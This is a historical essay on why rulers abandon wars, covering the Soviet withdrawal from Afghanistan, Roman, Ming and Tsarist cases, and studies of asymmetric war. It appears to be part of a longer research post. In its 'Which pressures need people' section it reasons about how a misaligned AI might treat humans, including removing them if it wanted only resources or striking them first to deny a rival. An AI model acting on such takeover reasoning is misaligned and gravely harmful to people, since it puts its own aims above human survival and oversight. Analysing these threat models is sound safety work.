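A small communist party seized power in Kabul in April 1978, and much of the countryside soon revolted against it. Moscow refused as many as thirteen requests for combat troops. Then, in late 1979, five men informally decided to send them, meeting in the office of the Soviet party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, according to Halliday (1999), in *Soviet foreign policymaking and the Afghanistan war*. The Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, authorised the invasion on 12 December. Soviet special forces killed the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, whom Moscow distrusted, and Babrak Karmal replaced him. Soviet leaders feared that a government friendly to the United States would take over on their southern border, and that the fall of a loyal communist party would hurt their standing with other allies. Karmal told a colleague that the troops would stay for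 six months.

The troops' task was limited to securing the main cities and roads, weakening the mujahideen resistance fighters, and closing the border with Pakistan, through which the fighters received weapons paid for by the United States and Saudi Arabia. About 100,000 men, later 120,000, held the cities but never closed the border. The historian Artemy Kalinovsky (2009) recounts in *A Long Goodbye* that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked his senior commander on the ground, Sergei Sokolov, to at least close the border. Sokolov apparently replied that he could, but in March 1984 he admitted to Soviet advisers in Afghanistan that it was not possible for the time being.

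That August, Ustinov and the head of the KGB, the security service, told the Politburo that "bandits" controlled 80 per cent of the country, but nobody proposed a radical change. The high command had made clear by 1982 that it could not crush the mujahideen. Johnson had to change policy within two months of the Tet offensive, but the Politburo could leave its policy largely unchanged for years after its generals had stopped believing in victory.

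### The decision of 1985 and the deadline of 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985 and asked for a review of the war within weeks. In October he told the Afghan leader, Karmal, that Soviet troops would be out by the following summer and that the Afghans would have to defend their revolution themselves. Mohammad Najibullah, who replaced Karmal in 1986, was in the room and remembered that Karmal's face went white. Karmal warned that if the Soviets left now, they would have to send a million soldiers next time.

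On 17 October Gorbachev read to the Politburo from letters by Soviet citizens about crippled soldiers and dead sons. Some of the letters blamed the Politburo directly. He then said that the Soviet Union would leave with or without Karmal's agreement, and nobody objected. Kalinovsky calls this a decision to withdraw made without a plan for how to do it. The following July Gorbachev announced that six regiments would go home by the end of the year, but the mujahideen had no aircraft, and three of the six were anti-aircraft regiments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Plan Cutbacks in Afghanistan* (1986).

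The Politburo discussed the war again on 13 November 1986. According to the official working record, *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes (excerpt)* (1986) in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Gorbachev complained that the war had lasted six years and could last another twenty or thirty if nothing changed. He wanted it over in one year, or two at most. Andrei Gromyko, one of the five men who had decided to invade, agreed. He said that as many conscripts deserted from the Afghan army as joined it, and that the Soviet Union should now aim for a neutral Afghanistan.

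Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev told the meeting that Soviet soldiers had at some point occupied every piece of land in Afghanistan, yet rebels still held most of the territory. He said the army had solved every military problem it met but gained nothing, because the Afghan government could not establish its authority in the places the army had cleared. "We have lost the battle for the Afghan people," he said. The army could maintain the current situation, he added, but the war would then go on for a long time. Yuli Vorontsov, a diplomat, reported that only 5 million of the country's 18 million people lived under government control. Peasants in some rebel areas were better supplied than those on the government's side because goods came in from Pakistan.

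Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev took his own notes of the meeting, *Politburo on Afghanistan* (1986), and their wording differs. In them, Akhromeyev said outright that most Afghans now supported the counter-revolution, and Gorbachev remarked that it was not as if they wanted socialism there. In both versions, Gorbachev said half the troops would leave in 1987 and half in 1988, and Akhromeyev assured him that the United States would not send its own forces in afterwards.

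By late 1986 the Soviet Union had much less at stake in Afghanistan than in 1979. The Politburo had sent troops to save a communist ally and keep the Americans out. Now it would settle for a neutral neighbour, and its senior military officer did not expect the Americans to move in. Vietnam had likewise come to matter less to the United States as its quarrel with China eased.

### Why it took two more years

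Half the troops were supposed to leave in 1987, but the withdrawal did not start until the following spring, and it ended about six weeks late. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 23 February 1987 that he could leave quickly and blame everything on his predecessors, but that India and friendly governments in Africa worried that a defeat would weaken Soviet authority among the movements Moscow supported. At the same meeting he said that a million Soviet soldiers had passed through Afghanistan, apparently in vain, and asked why those people had died. The British diplomat Rodric Braithwaite quotes this remark in a debate about Kalinovsky's book, which is based on his thesis (Radchenko, Braithwaite and colleagues (2012), in *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*). Although Gorbachev had no election to lose, he felt that he owed the Soviet people an explanation for past deaths, which a purely calculating ruler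 would have left out of the decision.

The Afghan communists also worked against the withdrawal. They stood to lose their country and probably their lives, as the settlers in Algeria stood to lose their farms, and they pressed Soviet officials in Kabul to widen military operations. The KGB and army officials there backed rival factions of the Afghan party and sent Moscow contradictory advice. General Valentin Varennikov, the defence ministry's representative in Kabul, pushed for a fast exit, although he was no liberal and joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991.

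According to *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009), Soviet leaders did not agree on a withdrawal timetable until the autumn of 1987. Gorbachev announced it on 8 February 1988. Afghanistan and Pakistan signed the Geneva Accords on 14 April, with the Soviet Union and the United States as guarantors, and the first troops left in May. The accords did not stop American and Pakistani aid to the mujahideen, so Gorbachev withdrew without the concession his diplomats had sought for years.

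Even then, some of Gorbachev's colleagues resisted a full withdrawal. When Najibullah begged for help in January 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, who had a reputation as a liberal, and the conservative KGB head, Vladimir Kryuchkov, proposed leaving some Soviet troops behind. Advisers laid out five options for a decision on 24 January, according to the summary in the Bukovsky Archive's *Leave Afghanistan [2] (24 Jan ’89* Pb)* (2016). The army wanted to leave completely, and Gorbachev sided with it. The last troops crossed the bridge at Termez on 15 February.

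### Money, families and veterans

The Soviet economy was in poor shape by the mid-1980s, so it is tempting to conclude that the country could no longer afford the war. Kalinovsky found a state planning memorandum that lists what the Soviet army's operations and the military aid to Kabul cost together:

| Year | Cost in millions of rubles |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 1,579 |
| 1985 | 2,624 |
| 1986 | 3,197 |
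| 1987 | 4,116 |

The war cost more than two and a half times as much in 1987 as in 1984. But even the 1987 figure was only about 5 per cent of the whole military budget, which Gorbachev put at 77.3 billion rubles in 1989. (Kalinovsky's dollar figures give an even smaller share, apparently because he read the official rate of about 0.65 rubles to the dollar as 0.65 dollars to the ruble.) The Soviet Union could have gone on paying for the war. Gorbachev called it a bleeding wound, but Kalinovsky wrote in his book that the blood came "from a small vein of a large animal".

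The Soviet Union also had fewer dead and wounded than the United States had in Vietnam. The official count, which the party's Central Committee received the day after the last soldier left, was 13,826 dead and 49,985 wounded, 7,281 of whom could not return to duty. A later book by the Russian General Staff puts the dead at about 26,000, and nobody has fully explained the gap. Disease put more than 400,000 men out of action for a time. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) reports a scholarly consensus that the war killed at least a million Afghan civilians. Their deaths put hardly any pressure on Moscow.

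Soviet families protested mostly by letter. In April 1985 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that letters about Afghanistan were pouring into the Central Committee and the newspaper *Pravda*. People had begun to sign their names, and one general wrote that he could not explain to his men why they were there. Some Muslim conscripts resisted openly, as in June 1985, when Chechen recruits clashed with their officers over their refusal to fight fellow Muslims. None of this became a mass movement, and the unrest in Soviet Central Asia that the CIA hoped for never came.

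By 1985 the press was printing letters about young veterans who could not settle back into Soviet life, including one who was enraged by the corruption he found there. Gorbachev had allowed this coverage by relaxing the rules on reporting that summer, when Soviet television first showed fighting in Afghanistan, for two and a half minutes. Kalinovsky thinks Gorbachev used the discontent to win over his colleagues rather than reacting to it. That fits the order of events, since he had wanted to leave from the start and read the letters aloud to people who might have resisted. However, he could only use the letters because the Politburo cared to some extent about what the public felt. Gromyko told its members in November 1986 that the people would breathe a sigh of relief if the leadership moved towards a settlement.

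### American missiles and American trust

Many American Cold War officials believed that the Stinger, a missile one man could carry, drove the Soviets out. The United States gave it to the mujahideen, who first fired it in September 1986 and could then threaten the helicopters that Soviet tactics depended on.

The political scientist Alan Kuperman disputed this in a 1999 article on the Stinger. Soviet crews adapted by flying at night, very low or very high, and by fitting devices that confused the missile's heat sensor. These changes brought their losses back down, but made their bombing less accurate and probably killed more civilians. The dates are also evidence against the claim. Gorbachev had won the Politburo's agreement to leave eleven months before anyone fired a Stinger in Afghanistan. When he set the two-year deadline, the missile had been in use for about seven weeks, and neither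 version of that day's discussion mentions it. An article in Small Wars Journal likewise describes the Stinger as an effective weapon that had little or no influence on the decision.

Stinger missiles may still have influenced the withdrawal. The Politburo agreed to it only in principle in 1985 and set the real timetable in late 1987, after the mujahideen had been using Stingers for a year. James Graham Wilson, a historian at the State Department, pointed out in the debate on Kalinovsky's book that the Soviet military's records are too incomplete to show what the missile did in the field. He also thought that American support as a whole might matter more than one weapon. That seems right, because without foreign money and arms the mujahideen might not have lasted long enough for Akhromeyev to tell the Politburo that the war had no end in sight.

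Gorbachev's strongest reason to leave was probably that the war stood in the way of better relations with the United States, which he wanted so that he could slow the arms race and repair the economy. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Ron and Mikhail’ Summit Turns to Afghanistan Issue* reported that members of Congress told him at the Washington summit of December 1987 that assurances on Afghanistan would help get the new missile treaty through the Senate. In the terms of the inequality, the outside option had improved. The Soviet Union could afford the war, but the same leader could now get something he wanted more by ending it.

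This explanation has two problems. First, President Ronald Reagan offered in late 1985 to help with a settlement, and Gorbachev didn't take up the offer. Kalinovsky suspects that this prolonged the war by several years. Second, the two governments signed the missile treaty while more than 100,000 Soviet soldiers were still in Afghanistan, so the war had not made cooperation impossible. *Internal Battles and External Wars*, an essay the political scientist Sarah Mendelson first published in 1993, puts less weight on the international scene and more on how certain ideas reached the political agenda at home. On her account, Gorbachev could act only once he had removed conservatives from the leadership. More recent historians doubt that the leadership split so clearly into conservatives and liberals, and the liberal Shevardnadze's plea to keep troops in Kabul supports their doubts.

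The remaining explanation is that the ruler believed more fighting would not produce the result he wanted, and had other plans. Both were true of de Gaulle in 1959, but he withdrew faster. He offered self-determination about fifteen months after taking office, and Algeria was independent less than three years later. The Soviet command had given up on victory by 1982, but its last troops left seven years later. Some of that delay came from having three ailing party leaders in a row, and Braithwaite considers Gorbachev's three years of negotiation quite normal. But the Soviet government also had little reason to hurry, because it could hide the war and easily pay for it.

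### Leaving without losing interest

The Soviet Union kept trying to win in Afghanistan after its soldiers left. According to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov told the Politburo in the war's seventh year that it was better to pay with money and kerosene than with men. Moscow followed that policy after February 1989, sending Najibullah arms, fuel, food and advisers. His army held the city of Jalalabad against a large mujahideen offensive that spring.

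Weitz, in *Moscow's Endgame in Afghanistan*, argues that this strategy nearly worked. Without a foreign army as their common enemy, the mujahideen turned on one another, and their foreign backers began to waver. The withdrawal had made the remaining goal cheaper and perhaps easier to reach. Washington had dropped its earlier talk of a mutual withdrawal of outside forces and insisted in 1988 on arming the mujahideen further, as the National Security Archive (2019) documents.

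Soviet aid ended for a different reason. After the failed coup of August 1991, Gorbachev lost control of Afghan policy to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, who saw no point in the aid. In September the Soviet and American governments agreed to stop supplying both sides. Najibullah's government fell in April 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The Soviet Union in effect withdrew twice. In 1989 it gave up a costly method but kept its aim. It gave up the aim only in 1991, when the treasury was empty and new people with different goals had taken over. Someone watching from Kabul in spring 1989 could easily have thought it had already given up the aim.

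### Emperors who let go: Germany, Mesopotamia and Vietnam

The Soviet Union was a modern state with newspapers and conscription, and it at least pretended to answer to its people, which earlier rulers did not. The evidence on those earlier rulers' motives is much thinner, and most of it comes from writers who lived long after the events or had reasons to flatter or blame.

In AD 9 German tribes under Arminius destroyed three Roman legions east of the Rhine. A few years later Germanicus, the nephew and adopted son of the emperor Tiberius, led eight legions back into Germany. He won two large battles in AD 16, then lost many ships and men in a storm on the North Sea. He asked for one more year to finish the conquest, but Tiberius called him home to a triumph. Tacitus, who wrote about a century later and disliked Tiberius, reports in the *Annals* that the emperor thought Rome had taken its revenge,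 the losses were heavy, and the tribes could be left to fight each other. Within a year Arminius was indeed at war with a rival German king, and his own relatives killed him soon afterwards.

Tacitus thought these reasons were a pretext and that Tiberius envied Germanicus his success. Tiberius also had reason to fear him. When Tiberius came to power in AD 14, the legions on the Rhine mutinied over pay and length of service, and some of the men offered to make Germanicus emperor. Tiberius faced no voters, but his army could replace him, and that would have become more likely if Germanicus had conquered Germany with eight loyal legions.

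A century later the emperor Trajan conquered Armenia and Mesopotamia from the Parthians, whose empire was centred on Iran. Mesopotamia revolted in 116, while Jewish communities were also revolting in Egypt, Cyprus and Cyrene. Trajan died in August 117, and his successor, Hadrian, gave up nearly everything beyond the Euphrates. The *Historia Augusta*, a late and often unreliable collection of imperial biographies, lists unrest in Britain, on the Danube and in North Africa at the same time. It adds that Hadrian cited an old Roman precedent for freeing a people Rome could not hold. Hadrian needed the legions elsewhere and had to secure his throne. Within a year four former consuls, including one of Trajan's best generals from the eastern war, had been killed on charges of plotting against him.

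Hadrian gave up some of Trajan's conquests but kept Dacia, roughly today's Romania. According to the fourth-century historian Eutropius, he thought of leaving Dacia too, but his friends talked him out of it because Trajan had settled large numbers of Roman citizens there. If Eutropius is right, settlers could make a province hard to give up even for a ruler who faced no voters.

The Ming dynasty's withdrawal from Vietnam is the best documented of the three. The Yongle emperor conquered the country in 1407 and made it a Chinese province. In 1418 Lê Lợi, a landowner, started a rebellion that the Chinese garrisons could not put down. Yongle's grandson, the Xuande emperor, inherited the war in 1425, and with it a treasury that had paid for a new capital at Beijing, great ocean voyages and repeated campaigns against the Mongols. Zhang Fu, who had led the conquest of Vietnam, wanted to send more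 troops, but the grand secretaries Yang Shiqi and Yang Rong wanted to leave. They reminded the emperor that the Han dynasty had once given up a rebellious territory on the southern island of Hainan without disgrace.

In the autumn of 1427 Lê Lợi's men ambushed a Ming relief army and killed its commander. The Chinese general in Hanoi then made peace without waiting for permission, and the emperor accepted it. The Ming had invaded with the stated purpose of restoring the Trần dynasty, so Lê Lợi helped the emperor save face by producing a supposed Trần heir for him to recognise. The heir soon died, and Lê Lợi took the throne himself.

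China's withdrawal was partly a defeat, so it is a weaker example than the Soviet case of a ruler leaving a war he could have continued. But China could still have raised another army, as Zhang Fu wished. The emperor decided that a province that produced rebellion instead of revenue was not worth another army while the Mongols remained a threat near his capital.

### The Caucasus: land without its people

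Russia's tsars, who ruled without a parliament, kept fighting in the Caucasus for decades rather than withdraw, despite losing tens of thousands of soldiers to combat and disease in the mountains. Historians usually date the war from 1817 to 1864.

The war in the eastern half of the region, Chechnya and Dagestan, ended much as conquests usually do. The resistance leader Imam Shamil surrendered in 1859, and Russia for the most part governed the people he had led and left them many of their own customs. The Circassians lived in the western half, along the Black Sea. Russia had just lost the Crimean War to Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire, and its generals feared that the next enemy would land on that coast and arm the Circassians. They therefore planned to drive the Circassians out of the mountains and replace them with Cossacks, Russia's frontier soldier-farmers.

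Tsar Alexander II met Circassian delegates in September 1861. By most accounts they were willing to accept Russian rule if Russia removed its forts and new settlements from their land. He gave them a choice between moving to the plains along the Kuban river, under Russian supervision, and leaving for the Ottoman Empire. The army then cleared the valleys one by one, burning villages and crops, and declared victory in the spring of 1864. Adolf Berzhe, a Russian official who collected the figures, counted nearly 500,000 people who left between 1858 and 1865, and many historians think the true number was higher. Large numbers died of hunger and disease on the beaches, on overcrowded ships and in Ottoman camps. Georgia's parliament recognised these events as genocide in 2011, but Russia does not recognise them as such.

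Rostislav Fadeyev, a general who had served in the war, explained the policy shortly afterwards in a series of published letters. He wrote that the state needed the Circassians' land but did not need the Circassians themselves.

That sentence marks the main difference between this war and the withdrawals. A ruler who wants subjects wants people to obey him, pay taxes, serve in his army or run a friendly government. Their resistance makes the war harder and more expensive, and it also makes winning less worthwhile, because a population that will not cooperate is of little use to him. Akhromeyev's report described this problem. The Soviet army could occupy any valley in Afghanistan, but the Politburo wanted a government that Afghans would support, and occupying valleys did not produce one.

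A ruler who wants the land gets most of what he wants even if every inhabitant hates him, because a harbour or a mountain pass is just as useful without the people who used to live there. He still loses men and money to their resistance, so it raises C in the inequality and may lower p, but it does not change S. Removing the people can even look like a way to save money, since it ends the resistance for good and frees the army that was guarding against it. The Circassians offered to submit, but this did not save them, because the government wanted their coast rather than their obedience.

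Alexander II wanted land, but he did not fight for every piece of it. In 1867, three years after the expulsion of the Circassians, he sold Alaska to the United States for 7.2 million dollars. Alaska was far away, brought in little money and would have been hard to defend against Britain, whereas the Circassian coast bordered his empire and his generals believed that a rival could use it against him. Rulers who want subjects can also treat them brutally. The Soviet air force bombed villages and drove millions of Afghans into exile while the Politburo was trying to win the country over.

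### Which pressures need people

All five rulers were under pressure, and each weighed it against what he hoped to gain.

| Ruler | What he mainly wanted | Pressures to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiberius, Germany, AD 16 | Revenge and a secure frontier | Losses, restless legions, a popular general | Withdrew to the Rhine |
| Hadrian, Mesopotamia, 117 | Provinces that would obey and pay | Revolts, too few legions, rivals at home | Gave up most of the conquest |
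| Xuande, Vietnam, 1427 | A tax-paying province | Defeats, treasury, advisers, the Mongols | Recognised a Vietnamese king |
| Alexander II, Circassia, 1864 | A safe coast | Losses and treasury | Expelled the inhabitants |
| Gorbachev, Afghanistan, 1989 | A friendly, later a neutral, neighbour | Generals, relations with the West, families | Withdrew the army, kept sending aid |

Soldiers put pressure on these rulers because they could refuse to fight, desert, or choose another emperor. Officials applied quieter pressure. A marshal could tell the Politburo that it had lost, and a general in Hanoi could make peace on his own authority and leave his emperor to approve it. Both kinds of pressure depend on subordinates with minds of their own, so an AI whose copies shared its goals would face neither. It would still need accurate reports from the field, and Sokolov's promise to close the border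 shows how long a war can continue when leaders rely on a bad report.

A ruler's treasury depends partly on people, since taxpayers can resist and creditors can refuse to lend. But resources would still be limited without taxpayers or creditors. Hadrian could not station the same legion in Mesopotamia and on the Danube at the same time, however obedient it was, and an AI could not use the same electricity for two purposes.

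A ruler faces pressure from rivals whether or not he has subjects. The Mongols would have threatened the Ming even if every Chinese peasant had supported the war in Vietnam. But the effect of a rival depends on where the disputed land lies. The Xuande emperor had a reason to leave Vietnam because the Mongols threatened him elsewhere, while Alexander II had a reason to finish the war in the Caucasus because he expected Britain and the Ottomans to attack through it. An AI facing a rival AI might therefore leave humans alone to concentrate on the rival, or move against humans first so that the rival could not use them.

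A misaligned AI that wanted human obedience, labour or approval would be in something like the Soviet position, and people could make ruling them worthless by refusing to cooperate. If it wanted only energy, materials and safety from interference, it would be closer to Alexander II's position, and human resistance would give it a reason to remove the humans. Unlike Alexander, it would have nowhere to send them. The Ottoman Empire took in the Circassians who survived the Black Sea crossing.

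## What comparisons of many wars show

A few famous wars are not enough to show why imperial powers withdrew, because the possible causes usually occur together. When France fought in Algeria, it was a democracy, it was a foreign occupier, it had a mechanized army, and its own survival was not at risk. Any of these could explain why it left. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to separate such causes by comparing dozens or hundreds of wars.

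### Limited wars and competing aims

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack also argued that the two sides gave the war different priority, because only the weaker side was fighting for its survival. A government puts a total war, one for survival, before everything else it does. In a limited war, the army competes with schools, housing and every other claim on the state for money and attention, and the government may put those claims first even if the army has not lost a battle.

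The stronger side therefore fights with only a small part of its strength. At its peak, the American force in Vietnam was about a quarter of one per cent of the country's population. Mack thought guerrillas could exploit this limit. Troops are easy to attack when they spread out to control a country, but gathering them in large bases leaves the villages to the insurgents. Only reinforcements solve the problem, and sending them deepens the quarrel at home over the war. A cabinet that spends its time defending the war then gets little else done.

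Mack expected the same competition in dictatorships, though mostly inside the ruling group. In Portugal, still a dictatorship when he wrote most of the article, he saw one camp that believed in Portuguese Africa, another that looked to Brazil, and younger technocrats who wanted closer ties with the European Community and knew this required ending the African wars. The regime was divided over whether there was a better option elsewhere, even though the public could not protest openly.

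Portugal still held on to its colonies longer than Britain and France, which were much stronger. Mack thought this was because Portugal had more to lose. British and French companies could keep their African investments after independence, but foreign companies increasingly dominated the main businesses in Portugal's colonies, so Portugal would have lost its profits along with its political control.

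Mack built this argument mostly on wars that the insurgents had won. Those wars can show how a strong power loses, but not how often it wins under the same conditions. He also discussed two opposite cases, the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and explained them by the speed of the repression and the importance of both countries to Soviet security. That may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can say the stakes were high whenever the strong side stays. Mack doubted that statistics could settle the question, because he thought there were too few wars of this type and that researchers who added other types to enlarge the sample hid the pattern they were looking for.

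According to a review by Ian Bertram, a US Air Force major, the historian Larisa Deriglazova used two databases of international conflicts in her book *Great Powers, Small Wars* (2014), then studied Britain's colonial wars after 1945 and the American war in Iraq. She concluded that great powers lose when events at home wear down their will to continue. Bertram accepted her figures but objected to her choice of cases, because Britain was a fading empire in those years and the United States went into Iraq at the height of its power.

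### Strategies that match and strategies that don't

Arreguin-Toft disputed Mack's idea that a very strong state has little at stake. In 1899 Britain went to war with two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa because it believed that the sea route to India and the empire itself depended on the Cape. He also pointed out that Mack's theory does not explain why strong states came to lose more often over time, even when the gap in power was just as wide.

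To test his own explanation, Arreguin-Toft first had to identify asymmetric wars. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if the stronger side's figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million soldiers, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers, so the ratio was about 50 to 1 after the halving.

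He then sorted the wars by strategy. The stronger side can attack the enemy's army directly, or it can attack civilians, which he calls barbarism. The weaker side can defend itself with a regular army or fight as guerrillas. In his theory, the stronger side wins when both armies fight in the open, because its greater strength decides the battle. It also wins when it uses barbarism against guerrillas, who depend on civilians for food, information and recruits. The weaker side wins when it fights as guerrillas and avoids the stronger side's army. It also wins when it defends itself with a regular army and the stronger side bombs its civilians, since bombing tends to harden their resistance.

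The results fit the theory quite well. The strong side won 76 per cent of the wars in which the approaches matched, and the weak side won 63 per cent of those in which they differed. Wars with different approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others. The weak side's advantage persisted even when it received no help from abroad. Arreguin-Toft thinks the extra time hurts the strong side. Leaders who promised a quick victory over a weak opponent have to escalate or look incompetent, and pressure to end the war grows either way. Mack's political explanation therefore still applies, but only to wars that drag on.

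The win rates by period come from the opening pages of Arreguin-Toft's later book. The shares of wars with different approaches, also by period, come from his original article, which uses a slightly smaller sample.

| Period | Strong side won | Wars with different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–1999 | 49% | 22% |

The two columns move together, but strategy can explain only a small part of the decline. The strong side won 76 per cent of the wars with matching approaches and 37 per cent of those with different approaches, a gap of 39 points. The share of wars with different approaches rose by 16 percentage points between the first period and the last, which should have lowered the strong side's win rate by about 0.16 × 39, or 6 points, but the rate fell by 39 points. The percentages also imply that the sample contains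 only about 22 wars with different approaches, so a few doubtful classifications could change the result noticeably.

Some of the classifications required difficult judgements. Arreguin-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. When a war involved several strategies, he reduces them to one. He classes the American bombing of North Vietnam as barbarism because it continued after McNamara's reports had put the military value of the destroyed targets at zero, though another historian might classify it differently.

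His theory implies that guerrillas survive partly because their enemies hold back. A more ruthless power can defeat guerrillas who would outlast a restrained one. Guerrillas leave their farms and families within the occupier's reach, which they can bear only if the occupier does not set out to destroy them. In March 1900 the Boer commanders chose to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps, though the British had not intended these deaths, and the Boers surrendered in 1902. In Vietnam, McNamara concluded in 1967 that reaching the enemy's breaking point would have required something close to genocide.

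### Machines, informers and foreign occupiers

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, looked to the way armies are built to explain why states came to win a smaller share of their wars against insurgents. They collected 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and a rebel side that fought mainly as guerrillas. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. The rate for other states fell similarly, from 80 per cent to 33 per cent (a draw counts as a failure in these figures). Many of those other states were fighting on their own soil and had nowhere to withdraw to. Since their win rate fell just as badly, the decline probably didn't come mainly from imperial publics growing tired.

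Lyall and Wilson argue that before 1914, soldiers had to buy, demand or steal their food from the people around them. They were often brutal, but they learned the local languages and disputes and found out who might inform on whom. A modern army runs on fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and drives past the villages. It knows less about the population, so it has trouble telling insurgents from bystanders. When it punishes both, bystanders have more reason to join the insurgents. In Vietnam, officials usually judged the hamlets that marines guarded on foot to be more reliable than similar hamlets that the army's mechanized units protected.

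To test this, Lyall and Wilson counted the soldiers per armoured vehicle in each army just before the war. The most mechanized quarter of armies had one vehicle for every 11 to 108 soldiers, while the least mechanized quarter had at most one for every 834. After 1917, moving from the least to the most mechanized quarter lowered a government's estimated chance of winning by 50 per cent. Fighting as a foreign occupier lowered it by 59 per cent, and facing insurgents with both foreign aid and a refuge across the border lowered it by 87 per cent. Mountains, which many writers consider a great help to guerrillas, made no clear difference.

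These estimates are rough. The fall due to mechanization could be anywhere from 7 to 89 per cent. For the change from foraging armies to mechanized ones, the margin of error even includes a fall of 155 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size. Nationalism and radio also spread after 1917, and the colonial empires ended, and a sample of this kind cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from those of trucks and tanks. Van Wie, who with Jacob Walden compared American and British units that rotated through Iraq, argues that an army's equipment should never be judged apart from how its commanders use it.

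Occupation had no measurable effect before 1918. Lyall and Wilson read the later change as a sign that nationalism, which mass literacy helped to spread, made populations harder to rule. Nineteenth-century occupiers already had less at stake than the people they were fighting, yet they usually won, so Mack's difference in stakes cannot be enough to defeat a strong power.

Guerrilla war is an unreliable way to defeat a government that cannot withdraw. In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) found that irregular civil wars last much longer than other civil wars but tend to end in victory for the government. Rebels win more often when they fight as a conventional army. These findings contrast with Lyall and Wilson's, perhaps partly because the two studies count draws differently. But outlasting a government also plausibly works better when its leaders can give up the war and still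 have a country.

### Whether democracies tire sooner

Gil Merom argues that democracy is a handicap in small wars. As Lyall and Wilson summarise him, educated middle-class voters will not accept the casualties or the moral compromises needed to defeat insurgents. A commander can often reduce one only by increasing the other, so voters may reject either choice. For example, shelling a village rather than sending soldiers in on foot protects the soldiers but endangers the villagers.

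Merom studied only democracies. Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, objects that most research on this question did the same, and so could not show whether autocracies do any better. Another problem is that democracies often fought insurgents as foreign occupiers, and occupiers of all kinds did worse in the twentieth century. Lyall therefore compared democracies with autocracies in similar wars. He found no sign that democracies lost more often or that their wars differed in length.

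Other findings on regime type are more mixed. In Lyall and Wilson's larger sample, regime type made no clear difference over the whole period, but more democratic states did somewhat worse after 1945. The political scientist Shale Horowitz lists several studies of civil wars that match Lyall's finding on duration and several that found shorter wars under authoritarian governments. Arreguin-Toft adds that authoritarian states do not win wars more often in general. He notes that soldiers who fight only because their officers threaten to shoot them may desert at the first opportunity.

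A simple comparison of win rates may also make democracies look weaker than they are. *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* reports that insurgencies are less likely to break out where political institutions provide public goods, such as schools and roads. If only the most determined rebels take up arms in such countries, the governments there face harder wars than the average dictatorship does.

American voters could still have been important in 1968. A failing war can end because voters turn against it or because generals and party leaders do. If both happen about equally often, a comparison of regimes will show no difference, even if public opinion did matter in Washington.

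### What the stronger side wants

In *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007), Patricia Sullivan compared 122 wars and military interventions since 1945 and found that strong states were more likely to fail the more their aims depended on the other side's compliance. An army can seize an island or overthrow a government by force alone, but a war meant to make a population obey or a foreign government change its policy succeeds only if the other side eventually complies.

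Her explanation is that the stronger side can estimate its opponent's weapons more easily than its opponent's willingness to suffer. Weapons are what matter if it only needs to destroy an army, but willingness to suffer matters more if it needs obedience. A government that underestimates that willingness will start a war it would have avoided had it known how much it would lose, and it quits once the losses become clear. In these cases the stronger side values the aim as much as it did before, but learns that C in the inequality was higher from the beginning than anyone thought.

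Sullivan's later book, *Who Wins?* (2012), reports that the five major powers failed in almost 40 per cent of their operations against weaker opponents after 1945. But the wars are hard to classify because governments often pursue several aims at once and change them along the way. In 2003 American forces overthrew the Iraqi government in about three weeks, then fought for years to establish one that Iraqis would accept. The war could count as a success at something force can achieve, a failure at something it cannot, or both. Her sample also contains little evidence about aims like Russia's on the Circassian coast, because major powers have rarely tried to empty a whole territory of its people since 1945.

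### Powers that cut back early

Strong states can also reduce their commitments before a war forces them to. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identified 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of great powers by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. In at least 11 of these cases, and perhaps as many as 15, the declining power retrenched, meaning that it cut military spending, reduced its forces or handed burdens to allies.

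Before 1914, for instance, Britain allied with Japan and settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, which let it bring warships home to face Germany. It changed its priorities without a lost war or an exhausted public. MacDonald and Parent argue that the speed of a country's decline is a better explanation of how far it retrenches than its domestic politics. Their sample includes Tsarist Russia as well as democratic Britain and France. Six of the 15 powers that may have retrenched later regained their former rank, while none of those that refused to cut back did.

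The study has only eighteen cases, and several are the same country at different dates, so they are not fully independent. It is also uncertain whether 11 or 15 of the powers retrenched, which is a large difference in such a small sample. Most importantly, a country can cut its budget or find an ally without giving up any war. The study is good evidence that states respond to a shortage of resources even when no public forces them to, but weaker evidence that they will leave alone people they are already fighting.

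### The conquests people forget

The wars in Algeria, Vietnam and Afghanistan are famous because their outcomes were surprising. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of the 200 wars from 1800 to 2003 in Arreguin-Toft's book. Even in the half-century with the most upsets, it won 21 of 43 wars. Most colonial conquests before 1914 succeeded, and few people outside the countries involved remember them.

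A researcher who studies only withdrawals can easily mistake a common condition for a cause. If the public was divided in all ten withdrawals in a study, but just as divided in most victories, the division doesn't explain the withdrawals. Mack mentions, for example, that the Boer War provoked real opposition in Britain, as the Irish rebellion did a few years later. Britain won the Boer War but left most of Ireland after the rebellion.

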